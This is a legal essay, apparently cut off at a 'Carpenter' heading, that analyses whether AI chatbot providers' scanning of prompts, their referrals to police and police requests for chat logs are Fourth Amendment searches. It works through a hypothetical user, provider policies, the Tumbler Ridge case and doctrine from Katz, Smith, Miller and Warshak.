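# Scanning of AI prompts for misuse and the Fourth Amendment's reasonable expectation of privacy

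## How AI providers scan prompts, and what the Fourth Amendment restrains

The companies that run AI chatbots, known as providers, scan prompts (anything a user types or uploads) for signs of misuse, such as plans for violence or images of child abuse, and sometimes pass what they find to the police. In the United States, this raises the question of whether the scanning counts as a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the Constitution that protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Courts usually start from *Katz v. United States* (1967), a Supreme Court case about a bugged phone booth, and ask whether the government has intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

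A hypothetical case helps separate the steps. Cole lost his warehouse job in the spring. When he opened his personal chatbot account, he clicked through terms of service that reserve the provider's right to monitor for abuse and report threats. Over three evenings, he writes to the chatbot about attacking the warehouse. On the first he mostly complains about his old supervisor, on the second he asks how someone might get past the front desk, and on the third he writes that he has picked a day.

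A classifier, a model that scores text for signs of a given kind of misuse, flags the third conversation. An employee of the provider reads it and the two before it and decides that the threat is real. The provider closes the account and sends the local police Cole's name, email address and some excerpts. A detective then asks for everything else in the account. That includes a year of chats about Cole's divorce and medication, which nobody at the provider has opened.

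The software's scan, the employee's reading, the report and the detective's request are four separate acts, and the government appears to carry out only the last.

### From flag to referral

In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its automated systems analyze both what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and other monitoring tools.

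Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of known illegal files. It works well on an abuse image that has circulated before, but it can't identify Cole's sentences, which match nothing on any list. Blocklists are cruder, since they catch only the items someone has put on them. Classifiers and reasoning models could pick Cole out. A classifier scores a piece of text, and the provider chooses the score at which the system flags it. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can take in a longer stretch of conversation and help distinguish a man with a grudge from a novelist writing a villain.

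Besides scanning prompts, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions that would help someone commit violence and to recognize warning signs that become clear only over a long conversation. A refusal by itself doesn't send Cole's conversation to a human reader, but a flag can.

OpenAI says it uses human readers because software can pick up a worrying signal without grasping what the user meant. Another reason is that most flags may be false alarms. In a hypothetical week, a provider handles 100 million conversations, 1,000 of them from people planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones would raise 950 correct flags and about 100,000 mistaken ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would point to a real threat. If the provider lowers the score needed for a flag, it will find some of the 50 plotters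 it missed, but its staff will also read the private chats of many more people who did nothing.

OpenAI's reviewers are staff trained on the company's policies who work in secure systems, with limited access to user information and under confidentiality rules. They look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and patterns in the user's behavior over time, so one flagged sentence can expose much more of the user's activity. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a policy violation or escalate the case for more detailed review. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages is "tiny" and cannot keep up.

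When reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once. It may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the same person from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, stays between the company and the user.

In a small number of cases, where there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates in more depth and rates the risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI can make a referral, which is a provider's unprompted report of a user to the police, even if the user has not spelled out a target, a method and a time. Under a separate arrangement, it may alert the parents of a teenager in acute distress if they have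 linked their account to the child's.

One OpenAI referral, in a case that began in Florida in March 2026, led to a conviction. 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, published on a South Korean news site, that a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend. He noted her hobbies and the places she went, described waiting for her in a gym parking lot, and claimed to have bought guns, although his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI detected and reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida, and he was soon arrested. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

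### What other providers do, and how long they keep it

The longer a provider keeps conversations, the more of them the police can later request. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says that if its trust and safety classifiers flag a consumer's chat or coding session as a violation of its usage policy, it keeps the prompts and replies for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. It also reserves the right to keep chats longer where the law requires it, to resolve disputes, or as necessary to combat violations.

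Business customers get much the same treatment as consumers. In commercial products that save conversations, such as Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic removes deleted chats and "incognito" chats from its storage within 30 days. Flagged conversations, including incognito ones, are exceptions, and the same two- and seven-year periods apply to them.

Google describes the monitoring of its Gemini chatbot in broader terms. Users can turn off a setting called Keep Activity, which controls whether Google saves their chats and uses them to improve its AI. Google stated in a May 2026 notice that even with the setting off, it still uses chats to respond to the user and to "help protect Google, our users, and the public," with help from human reviewers. Under a March 2025 version of the notice, Google kept conversations that human reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted their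 activity. It stored those copies separately from the user's account, which would make it harder for a detective to find them by name. Under both companies' rules, then, the conversations most likely to remain after a user tries to delete them are those the company has singled out for attention.

Some accounts get less scrutiny. Google has separate terms for business, school and public-sector customers of Workspace, and says generative AI does not change its privacy commitments to them. Some providers also agree with business customers to store nothing after sending the reply. Software can still score a prompt for misuse during processing, but little or nothing remains for an employee to read or a detective to request. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, a business account alone does not guarantee this.

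A person can avoid provider scanning by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and running it on a home computer. No company receives the prompts, so no company can scan or report them, and police who want them have to get hold of the computer. Police sometimes search a suspect's device for prompts to ordinary chatbots too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes a vandalism case in which police seized a suspect's phone, obtained his passcode and consent, and found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. The search did not involve OpenAI's monitoring or require the company to hand anything over.

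### Tumbler Ridge

The case that drew the most public attention to referrals happened in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there, six of them children, at a home and a secondary school, and then killed herself (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). Police counted about 25 more people injured (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

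OpenAI had known about her account since June 2025. Sixteen days after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, about how the company had handled it. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the case warranted a referral. They decided to ban the account, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning," the threshold for referral at the time, so OpenAI did not tell the police.

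The scanning did what OpenAI built it to do, and people read what it found. Critics objected to a later decision, in which a company with no police powers and only a partial view of someone's life had to judge how dangerous that person was.

She also got around the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed. OpenAI discovered it after her name was released by the police, then gave the account to them. O'Leary promised to improve detection of repeat violators and periodically check the thresholds for automated flags.

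She also described looser criteria for referral, which let OpenAI report a user who hasn't disclosed a target, means or timing. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. According to the letter, OpenAI began working on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago," which was before the shooting. Two months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

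British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that one phone call to the national police could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It is hard to know whether a call would have done so, since the police would have had to act on the warning and keep acting on it for eight months. The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered the company to produce documents about its policies and the chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

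The Fourth Amendment does not govern Canadian police, but the Tumbler Ridge case still matters to American users because OpenAI has changed its rule for deciding whom to report, and that rule also applies to them.

### How often information passes to the police

OpenAI disclosed on October 30 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the looser criteria raised the number, or how many of the reports concerned people who posed no danger. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those details.

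Police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer after a referral that OpenAI held up as a success. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo traced the information from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies the charge and objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter because a prompt can read very differently once the reader knows what the chatbot had just suggested.

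The police may also approach the provider first, as Cole's detective would when asking for the rest of the account. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI requires a subpoena, court order or search warrant from American authorities before it discloses "non-content" data, such as a name, an email address or payment details. It requires a warrant or its equivalent for the content of prompts and replies. It makes an exception where it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it. While a detective applies for a warrant, he can ask OpenAI to preserve the data for 90 days, and then for another 90. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids that or an emergency makes it dangerous. Much of this policy reflects the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute of 1986.

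OpenAI publishes counts of these requests. In the table, the number in brackets is how many led the company to disclose data. OpenAI's totals for the first half of 2026 come without a disclosure count.

| Provider and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
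| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in about two-thirds of the non-content requests and five-sixths of the content requests, but in only one of the ten emergency requests, which officers make without legal process. The 62 successful content requests yielded data from 84 accounts. OpenAI had received 13 content requests in the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, content requests roughly doubled and non-content requests nearly tripled. Anthropic received far fewer, along with seven requests to preserve data. The table omits national security orders because US law lets companies report them only in wide ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249.

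In the first half of 2026, police and other agencies made 146 requests for the content of ChatGPT accounts, or about 73 a quarter, compared with OpenAI's 200 referrals to the police in a single quarter. The periods differ, and some cases will appear in both counts because a referral often leads to a warrant. Still, OpenAI now seems to alert the police to users on its own initiative more often than governments ask it for what users wrote.

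Child abuse reports are far more numerous. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material. An earlier OpenAI child safety report explains that the center reviews the reports and forwards them to law enforcement, and that several may concern the same user or file. Federal law requires providers to report this material when they find it. No equivalent federal duty covers a man who writes about attacking a warehouse, so Cole's provider can choose whether to report him.

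### The Fourth Amendment in brief

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures." It permits a warrant only if a sworn statement supports probable cause and the warrant specifically describes the place to search and the things to seize.

The Congressional Research Service summarizes two ways the government can conduct a Fourth Amendment search. It can physically intrude on a protected place to get information, or it can violate an expectation of privacy that society recognizes as reasonable. No one enters Cole's home to read his prompts, so his case depends mostly on the second. A seizure of property is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it.

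Police ordinarily need a warrant, a judge's written authorization, to conduct a search, with exceptions that include consent and emergencies. A warrant requires probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability that the police will find evidence of a crime where they want to search. That is well short of proof, and Cole's detective could probably use the provider's excerpts to meet it for the conversations about the warehouse. The warrant must also particularly describe what will be searched and seized, and he would have more trouble meeting that requirement for the rest of the account. The amendment's last clause exists to prevent general warrants, which the founding generation had known and which let officers rummage as they pleased. A judge might well ask what a year of chats about a divorce has to do with a threat made in one week.

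A defendant's main remedy for an unlawful search is suppression, the exclusion of the evidence from the criminal trial. The Supreme Court applied this rule to federal prosecutions in *Weeks v. United States* (1914) and to the states in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). The rule also covers evidence that the police find indirectly through an unlawful search. If the detective had no right to read Cole's excerpts but used them to get a warrant for his apartment, where officers found a gun, Cole's lawyer could ask the judge to exclude both the excerpts and the gun. The prosecution would then have to show an untainted route to the gun. Suppression does not help someone who is never put on trial, such as a user who only loses an account over a misread short story.

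The Court sees suppression as a way to deter police misconduct, so under the good-faith exception it does not suppress evidence where there was little misconduct to deter. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Court admitted evidence that officers had gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant that later proved invalid. It has since extended the exception to officers who relied on a statute later struck down (*Illinois v. Krull*, 1987) and to officers who followed binding appellate precedent later overturned (*Davis v. United States*, 2011).

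The Congressional Research Service found that, as of May 2026, federal courts did not appear to have decided whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The first defendant to win that argument may still have his prompts shown to the jury under the good-faith exception, if the officers relied on a statute or warrant that looked valid at the time. The exception is less likely to apply when a detective asks for a conversation and receives it without a warrant or statute to rely on. That gives police a reason to get a warrant even where they think the law does not require one.

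Whether there was a search depends on whether the law protects the user's interest in the prompts against the government, and on whether the government or someone acting for it looked at them. Arguments about AI monitoring often treat these as one question, but either condition can be met without the other. If a court held that Cole's prompts deserve as much protection as a sealed letter, the classifier and the employee would still not have searched them in the constitutional sense if they worked for the provider alone, because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government and its agents. Other laws govern private companies. If the detective instead read the chats himself without a warrant, there would still be no search if the court held that Cole lost the right to keep them from the police when he voluntarily gave them to the provider.

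Cole must win on both questions. His best chance is with the chats about his divorce and his medication. No one at the provider opened them, so the detective would be the first person to open them.

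## What Harlan's test asks, and what makes an expectation reasonable

The test a court would apply to Cole's prompts comes from a gambling case. In 1965, FBI agents suspected that Charles Katz was phoning in bets from a public booth in Los Angeles. Without a warrant, they attached a recording device to the outside of the booth and picked up his end of calls to Miami and Boston. Prosecutors used the recordings to convict him of transmitting wagering information by telephone, and an appeals court upheld the conviction because the agents had never entered the booth.

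The appeals court was following *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), in which the justices let federal agents tap a suspect's telephone lines without a warrant because the agents did not trespass on his property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), seven Supreme Court justices abandoned that rule and reversed the conviction. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that "the Fourth Amendment protects people, not places." He explained that the amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, even in his own home, but may protect what he tries to keep private, even in a place that anyone can enter. The government had argued that passers-by could see Katz because the booth was partly glass. Stewart replied that Katz was trying to keep out the "uninvited ear," not the "intruding eye."

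The agents had been careful, recording only about 18 minutes of talk. Stewart accepted that a judge could have authorized everything they did, but they lost because they hadn't asked one. He also cautioned that the amendment creates no general right to privacy, and that protecting people's privacy from one another is mostly a job for state law.

The majority opinion gave lower courts no formula for later cases. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who joined the majority, supplied one in a separate opinion that no other justice signed. A person must first have shown an actual, or subjective, expectation of privacy, and the expectation must also be one that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable. Harlan wrote that a man expects privacy at home, but not for things he leaves in plain view of outsiders, and that conversations in the open aren't protected from being overheard. He saw the phone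 booth as a temporarily private place. The Court later adopted his wording, which is now the usual test.

### Why the subjective part decides so little

The law professor Orin Kerr (2014), in *Katz Has Only One Step*, called the subjective part a "phantom doctrine." He reviewed decisions from 2012 and found that most opinions applying *Katz* never mentioned the subjective part. Judges who did mention it usually didn't apply it, and where they did, it didn't change the result. Kerr (2025) still describes the test as a single question in practice.

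In two examples from the Supreme Court, the objective part of the test settles whether a person is protected, whatever he expects. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court imagined a refugee from a totalitarian country who wrongly assumes that the American police listen to all his calls. He has no subjective expectation of privacy, but that shouldn't leave the police free to tap his phone. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the Court imagined a burglar in a summer cabin during the off season. He may be right to think that no one will disturb him, but he still gets no protection.

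*Do Subjective Expectations of Privacy Matter in Fourth Amendment Law?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds the practical reason that when prosecutors can prove a defendant expected no privacy, he'll normally fail the objective part too.

Harlan used the subjective part to explain why things left in plain view get no protection. He reasoned that their owner has shown no intention of keeping them to himself. Courts now tend to treat such exposure as a reason why an expectation is unreasonable, so the subjective part matters little. A judge would probably give little attention to what Cole believed about his chatbot account and much more to whether that belief was reasonable.

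### Four readings of "reasonable"

In *Four models of Fourth Amendment protection* (2007), Kerr called Harlan's test "the central mystery of Fourth Amendment law." He argued that the justices use one phrase for four different inquiries, often making several of them in the same opinion.

The most literal of these is what Kerr calls the probabilistic model, on which an expectation is more likely to be reasonable the less likely it was that the information would get out. In *Bond v. United States* (2000), a Border Patrol agent walked through a bus in Texas squeezing the bags in the overhead racks, and felt a brick of drugs in one of them. The Court held that this was a search, because bus passengers expect strangers to push their bags around but not to feel them carefully to work out what is inside. Odds alone can't settle the question, though, because the burglar in the cabin was very unlikely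 to be discovered and still had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

A judge can also look at how private the facts are. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), a state trooper led a drug dog around a car that another trooper had stopped for speeding. The Court found no search, because the dog's sniff could reveal only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to hide. By this reasoning, Cole would have a stronger privacy claim in his chats about his medication than in those about the warehouse. But the Court has often refused to rank facts by how private they are. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect the heat of marijuana lamps. The Court held that this was a search, however trivial the information. An officer also can't know what he will find before he looks, so a rule that depends on the findings can't guide him when he is deciding whether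 to look.

The positive law model relies on rules outside the Fourth Amendment, such as property law. In *Rakas*, police stopped a suspected getaway car and found a sawed-off rifle under the seat and shells in the glove compartment. The passengers did not claim to own the car, the rifle or the shells, and the Court held that they could not challenge the search. But property law does not always settle the question. In *Oliver v. United States* (1984), officers walked around a locked gate with a "No Trespassing" sign to reach a marijuana field, and the Court held that this was not a search even if it was a trespass.

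Finally, judges sometimes ask directly whether the Constitution ought to restrain a police practice. Stewart did this in *Katz* when he pointed to the role public telephones had come to play in private communication. If the police could bug any booth, people would lose something valuable, regardless of who owned the booth or how likely eavesdropping was.

Many scholars find this mixture embarrassing, because a justice can seemingly reach any result by picking the right reading. Kerr defends it because he thinks police work is too varied for any one of the proxies (odds, private facts, other law) to identify the practices that need a warrant. Asking the policy question directly doesn't work either, since each trial judge has to decide what category of practice a case belongs to, and judges will choose differently. Kerr would have the Supreme Court pick the reading that works best in each setting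 and lower courts follow it by analogy.

That is a sensible account of settled areas like cars and backyards. It helps less with a new kind of record, where the choice of analogy is itself in dispute. Cole's lawyer would talk about the intimacy of a year of chats and the harm to candor if police could read them freely. The prosecutor would talk about odds and point out that Cole knew a company was on the other end.

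### If expectations follow the law

Harlan came to distrust the wording of his own test. In *United States v. White* (1971), an informant named Harvey Jackson wore a hidden radio transmitter while he talked with James White about drugs, and federal agents listened in. Prosecutors couldn't find Jackson for the trial, so the agents testified to what they had heard. The Supreme Court ruled against White. Four justices reasoned that a man who confides in an associate already risks that the associate is working for the police, and that a transmitter doesn't change that risk.

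Harlan dissented, writing that people's expectations and the risks they take are "in large part reflections of laws." Because judges help make those laws, he argued, they should ask whether citizens ought to have to bear those risks, not just report what people expect. He would have weighed a practice's effect on people's sense of security against its usefulness to the police, and he thought secret transmission required a warrant. In Kerr's terms, he had moved to the policy reading.

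Critics of the test have turned the same observation into an objection, usually called circularity. It runs like this:

1. Government conduct is a search only if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy.
2. An expectation is reasonable only if people in general hold it.
3. What people expect depends on what the government does and what courts allow it to do.
4. So if the government announces that it will read everyone's mail, and courts let it begin, people will stop expecting their mail to be private.
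5. Reading the mail is then no longer a search, and the police need no warrant for it.

The government could abolish the right just by giving notice. A court's mistaken ruling about what the public expects would soon become correct, because the public would adjust its expectations to match. Etzioni (2014), in *Eight Nails into Katz's Coffin*, thought this flaw should have been enough to end the test.

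The argument is valid, but it needs both the second step and the third, and each of them is open to doubt.

The Court rejected the second step for extreme cases in a footnote to *Smith*. It gave the example of the government announcing on national television that officers would from now on enter all homes without a warrant. People might then really expect no privacy at home. But the Court said that where influences "alien to well-recognized Fourth Amendment freedoms" have conditioned people's expectations, those expectations can't set the limits of the right. A court should instead make a "normative inquiry", asking how much privacy people are entitled to expect.

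The footnote guards against the most blatant abuse, but it doesn't define which influences count as alien, and most changes in expectation are less obvious than a national broadcast. The Court also wrote it as an aside, in a case the defendant lost.

The third step is a psychological claim that researchers can test. In a 1993 study, Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher asked people to rate how intrusive they found many police practices. Respondents rated police perusal of bank records as quite intrusive, although the Court had held 17 years earlier that customers have no protected expectation of privacy in them. If the public simply absorbed the Court's rulings, those ratings should have been low. The study is a limited test of circularity because it measured attitudes at only one point in time, and because people can find something intrusive while fully expecting it to happen.

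The better test is to ask people the same questions before and after the law changes. *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (Kugler and Strahilevitz, 2017) does this with *Riley v. California*, the unanimous 2014 decision that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was surprising and led the evening news on two networks. The researchers surveyed American adults two weeks before the decision, a week after it, and one and two years later, with a new sample each time.

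Participants imagined that police had arrested someone for cocaine possession or attempted murder. They considered eight searches of the person's phone, such as reading the list of recent calls, and eight physical searches, such as opening packages in his car. For each search, they answered whether the person should expect it and whether the police would need a warrant. The table shows the averages on a five-point scale, where a higher score means people expected more privacy.

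| Survey | People | Expected privacy, phone | Phone searches thought to need a warrant | Expected privacy, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014, before the ruling | 700 | 2.79 | 66% | 2.31 |
| July 2014, one week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% | 2.41 |
| 2015 | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% | 2.34 |
| 2016 | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% | 2.40 |

Expectations about phones rose a little after *Riley* and had fallen back within a year. The rise came only from the 40 percent of respondents who said they had heard of the ruling. They scored 3.19 on the scale, compared with 2.88 for everyone else in that survey. Expectations about physical searches barely moved.

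I find the first row at least as informative as the second. Before *Riley*, people thought that about two-thirds of the phone searches required a warrant, even though federal appeals courts had often allowed police to search an arrested person's phone without one.

The result has limits. *Riley* gave people more privacy, while the objection is about losing it, and Kugler and Strahilevitz concede that a unanimous ruling for the police would have been a more powerful test. Two years is also a short time. Kugler and Strahilevitz distinguish a strong version of circularity, in which a famous ruling quickly changes expectations, from a weak version, in which the law enters popular culture over decades. Their surveys are evidence against the strong version but provide little evidence about the weak one.

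Some expectations did weaken during the study, though *Riley* could not explain the change. Asked whether it would violate people's reasonable expectations if law enforcement remotely switched on a laptop's webcam, respondents averaged 4.03 out of 5 in the first survey and 3.75 in the last. For obtaining someone's emails from an internet provider, the closest of these questions to Cole's situation, the average fell from 3.26 in July 2014 to 2.96 a year later, then rose to 3.07.

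At the end of the later surveys, the researchers also told participants about *Riley* and asked the phone questions again. Among people who hadn't known of the ruling, expected privacy rose from 2.83 to 3.67. Some were surely repeating what they had just read, but anyone who polls the public for a court still has to be careful about what they tell respondents first.

Kugler and Strahilevitz want judges to use such polls as a check on old precedents and out-of-touch courts. Their earlier research found that people who expected privacy in the location records held by phone companies outnumbered those who did not by 1.57 to 1, and the Court later protected such records in 2018. Slobogin (2013) instead drafted a model statute, in *Making the Most of US v Jones in a Surveillance Society*, based on proportionality, the idea that more intrusive surveillance should need stronger justification.

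Circularity would be a serious objection if the test only measured how many people expect privacy, but it is a much weaker objection to the test as courts apply it, since they have never relied on that number alone. However, the more a judge relies on what people ought to expect, the more the answer depends on the judge, and the strongest recent attack on the test focuses on that dependence.

### Gorsuch's attack and the majority's answer

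In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the reasoning. He wrote that Harlan's test has no basis in the text or history of the Constitution, which refers to persons, houses, papers and effects but not to expectations.

He also complained that he wouldn't know how to apply it. Perhaps a judge is supposed to find out what privacy people actually expect, but courts are badly placed to measure public opinion. Or perhaps the judge should decide what people ought to expect, but then judges are enforcing their own values rather than the law's. "In truth, nobody knows," he wrote. He compared the doctrine to the Court's obscenity cases of the 1960s, when the justices relied on knowing obscenity when they saw it.

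Gorsuch would ask whether what the government examined was one of the person's papers or effects, and then whether the government searched it. He concluded that the location history was Okello Chatrie's property, partly because Google's agreement called it "your" information and let him edit, export and delete it. He also relied on state laws that treat computer data as property. An advantage of this approach is that the police can't reduce a person's property rights by announcing that they plan to look at the data, but a company might be able to reduce them by rewriting its agreement.

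Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, answered mainly from precedent. She wrote that the Court had applied *Katz* faithfully for some 60 years, and had heard and rejected the same arguments in 2018. She saw no conflict between *Katz* and a property-based approach. Because property law influences what people in a society regard as private, she thought the two approaches would often give the same result, which she welcomed.

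Kagan acknowledged that no fixed set of rules determines which expectations are reasonable. There are "guideposts" that go back to the founding: the amendment protects the "privacies of life" against arbitrary power and is meant to obstruct "a too permeating police surveillance." Her opinion repeats a line from *Kyllo* about preserving the degree of privacy against the government that people had when the amendment was adopted.

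I don't think the guideposts answer Gorsuch's complaint about vagueness, because two judges can accept all of them and still disagree about chatbot logs. In a dissent, Justice Samuel Alito read the same line of cases and drew the opposite lesson, stressing how often the Court had refused to extend *Katz* in the last century, for example to curbside garbage and to surveillance from aircraft. But the guideposts do deal with circularity. If courts measure expectations by how much privacy people had against the government in 1791, no announcement can lower that standard.

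### Private from whom

Kagan's phrase "privacy against government" specifies whom the privacy is against, which Harlan's formula leaves out. People usually expect to keep a thing from some people but not others, and the Fourth Amendment concerns whether they can expect to keep it from the state.

*Stoner v. California* (1964), which Stewart wrote three years before *Katz*, shows that privacy doesn't require secrecy from everyone. Police investigating the robbery of a food market traced Joey Stoner to a hotel in Pomona. He was out, but the night clerk unlocked his room for them, and inside they found a pistol and a jacket like the one a robber had worn. The Court reversed Stoner's conviction. Stewart wrote that a hotel guest agrees to let maids, janitors and repairmen in to do their work, but that this permission doesn't extend to the police. The clerk couldn't consent for Stoner either, because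 the right belonged to the guest and not to the hotel.

A telephone caller in 1967 knew that the company carried his voice over its own equipment and that an operator could listen. Stewart pointed out in his 1979 dissent in *Smith* that the company could record or overhear any conversation, and yet *Katz* protected the conversation from the police. The majority in *Smith* found no protected expectation of privacy in the numbers a person dials.

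The distinction affects how a court should use the odds. In 2007, Kerr described the probabilistic model as concerned with the chance that information would reach "others or the police." The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Government’s Brief in United States v. Jones and the Four Models* (2011) instead describes it in terms of how common or expected the government's conduct is. Cole had some reason to expect that an employee of the provider might read a chat that the software flagged, but much less reason to expect a detective to read about his divorce. A survey that asked chatbot users only whether they think of their chats as private would not separate these two expectations. Kugler and Strahilevitz avoided this problem by asking about searches by police or law enforcement.

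The Court hasn't always kept them apart. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), police asked a trash collector to hand over the bags a man had left at the curb. The justices found no search, reasoning that animals, children and scavengers could have got into the bags, and that officers need not avert their eyes from what any member of the public could see. The decision can be reconciled with *Stoner*, because anyone walking by could open the trash, while the hotel let in particular people to do particular jobs. Cole's account is closer to the hotel room on this point, because strangers can't open it and the provider's staff open it only for certain purposes.

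The government would do better to compare Cole's provider to Jackson, the informant in *White*, than to a maid. A maid comes across a guest's belongings while doing something else, but White chose to talk to Jackson, and Cole chose to type his prompts to a company's machine. If the provider is like Jackson, Cole took the risk that it would repeat what he wrote.

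## Whether prompts stored by a company are protected from the government

The Court applied the reasoning of *White* to a company in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Firefighters had found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in a burning Georgia warehouse rented by Mitch Miller. Federal agents subpoenaed his two banks, which gave them his checks, deposit slips and statements. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective and that the agents had therefore seized the records illegally.

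The justices held that he had no protected interest in the records because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. Justice Lewis Powell, citing *White*, wrote that a depositor takes the risk, "in revealing his affairs to another," that the other person will pass them on to the government, even if he trusted the bank to keep them confidential.

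*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the idea to telephones. Baltimore police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. At their request and without a warrant, the phone company installed a pen register, which records the numbers dialed from a line. It showed a call from his home to hers. The Court ruled 5–3 that this was not a search, because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the company.

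Under the rule from these two cases, called the third-party doctrine, a person loses Fourth Amendment protection in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Congressional Research Service points out that a broad reading of the doctrine would leave a potentially vast amount of digital information unprotected, since people share it with technology companies whenever they use their products.

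*Smith* also weakens an argument Cole's lawyer would like to make, that only a machine ever processed the chats about the divorce. Smith similarly argued that automatic switching equipment had handled his local calls and no operator had heard the numbers. The Court replied that the equipment was the modern counterpart of the operator and that automation didn't change the constitutional result.

But the majority also stressed that a pen register couldn't record what callers said, or even whether a call went through. *Katz* still protected what they said. Cole's prompts are words, like those spoken in a phone call, but he sent them to a company, as a customer gives a deposit slip to a bank.

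### Email

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan and two other states, had to decide which side of that line email fell on. Federal agents suspected fraud at Steven Warshak's company, which sold a "male enhancement" pill called Enzyte. They obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider, NuVox, with a subpoena and a court order under the Stored Communications Act, neither of which required probable cause.

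The judges held that customers keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of email stored by a commercial provider, and that the government needs a warrant to make the provider disclose it. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) explain in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, a guide for defense lawyers, that the judges found the statute unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed access to content without a warrant. Warshak still lost on this point because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith.

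The court compared NuVox to the post office. Since 1878 the Supreme Court has protected sealed letters in the mail, even though a mail carrier could open them. The court found that *Miller* didn't apply for two reasons. Miller's papers were simple business records, while emails can contain any kind of confidential communication. And Miller's bank was supposed to use the information, while NuVox was an intermediary that carried messages meant for other people.

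Cole's chats clearly satisfy the part about confidential content. Whether his provider counts as an intermediary is much less clear. The analogy with letters also has a limit, because a letter's sender ordinarily loses protection in it once it reaches the person he wrote to. If the provider is the one Cole was writing to, his letter has arrived. (*Warshak* also left room for a different result where a customer's agreement gives the provider broader rights to monitor the account.)

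### Carpenter

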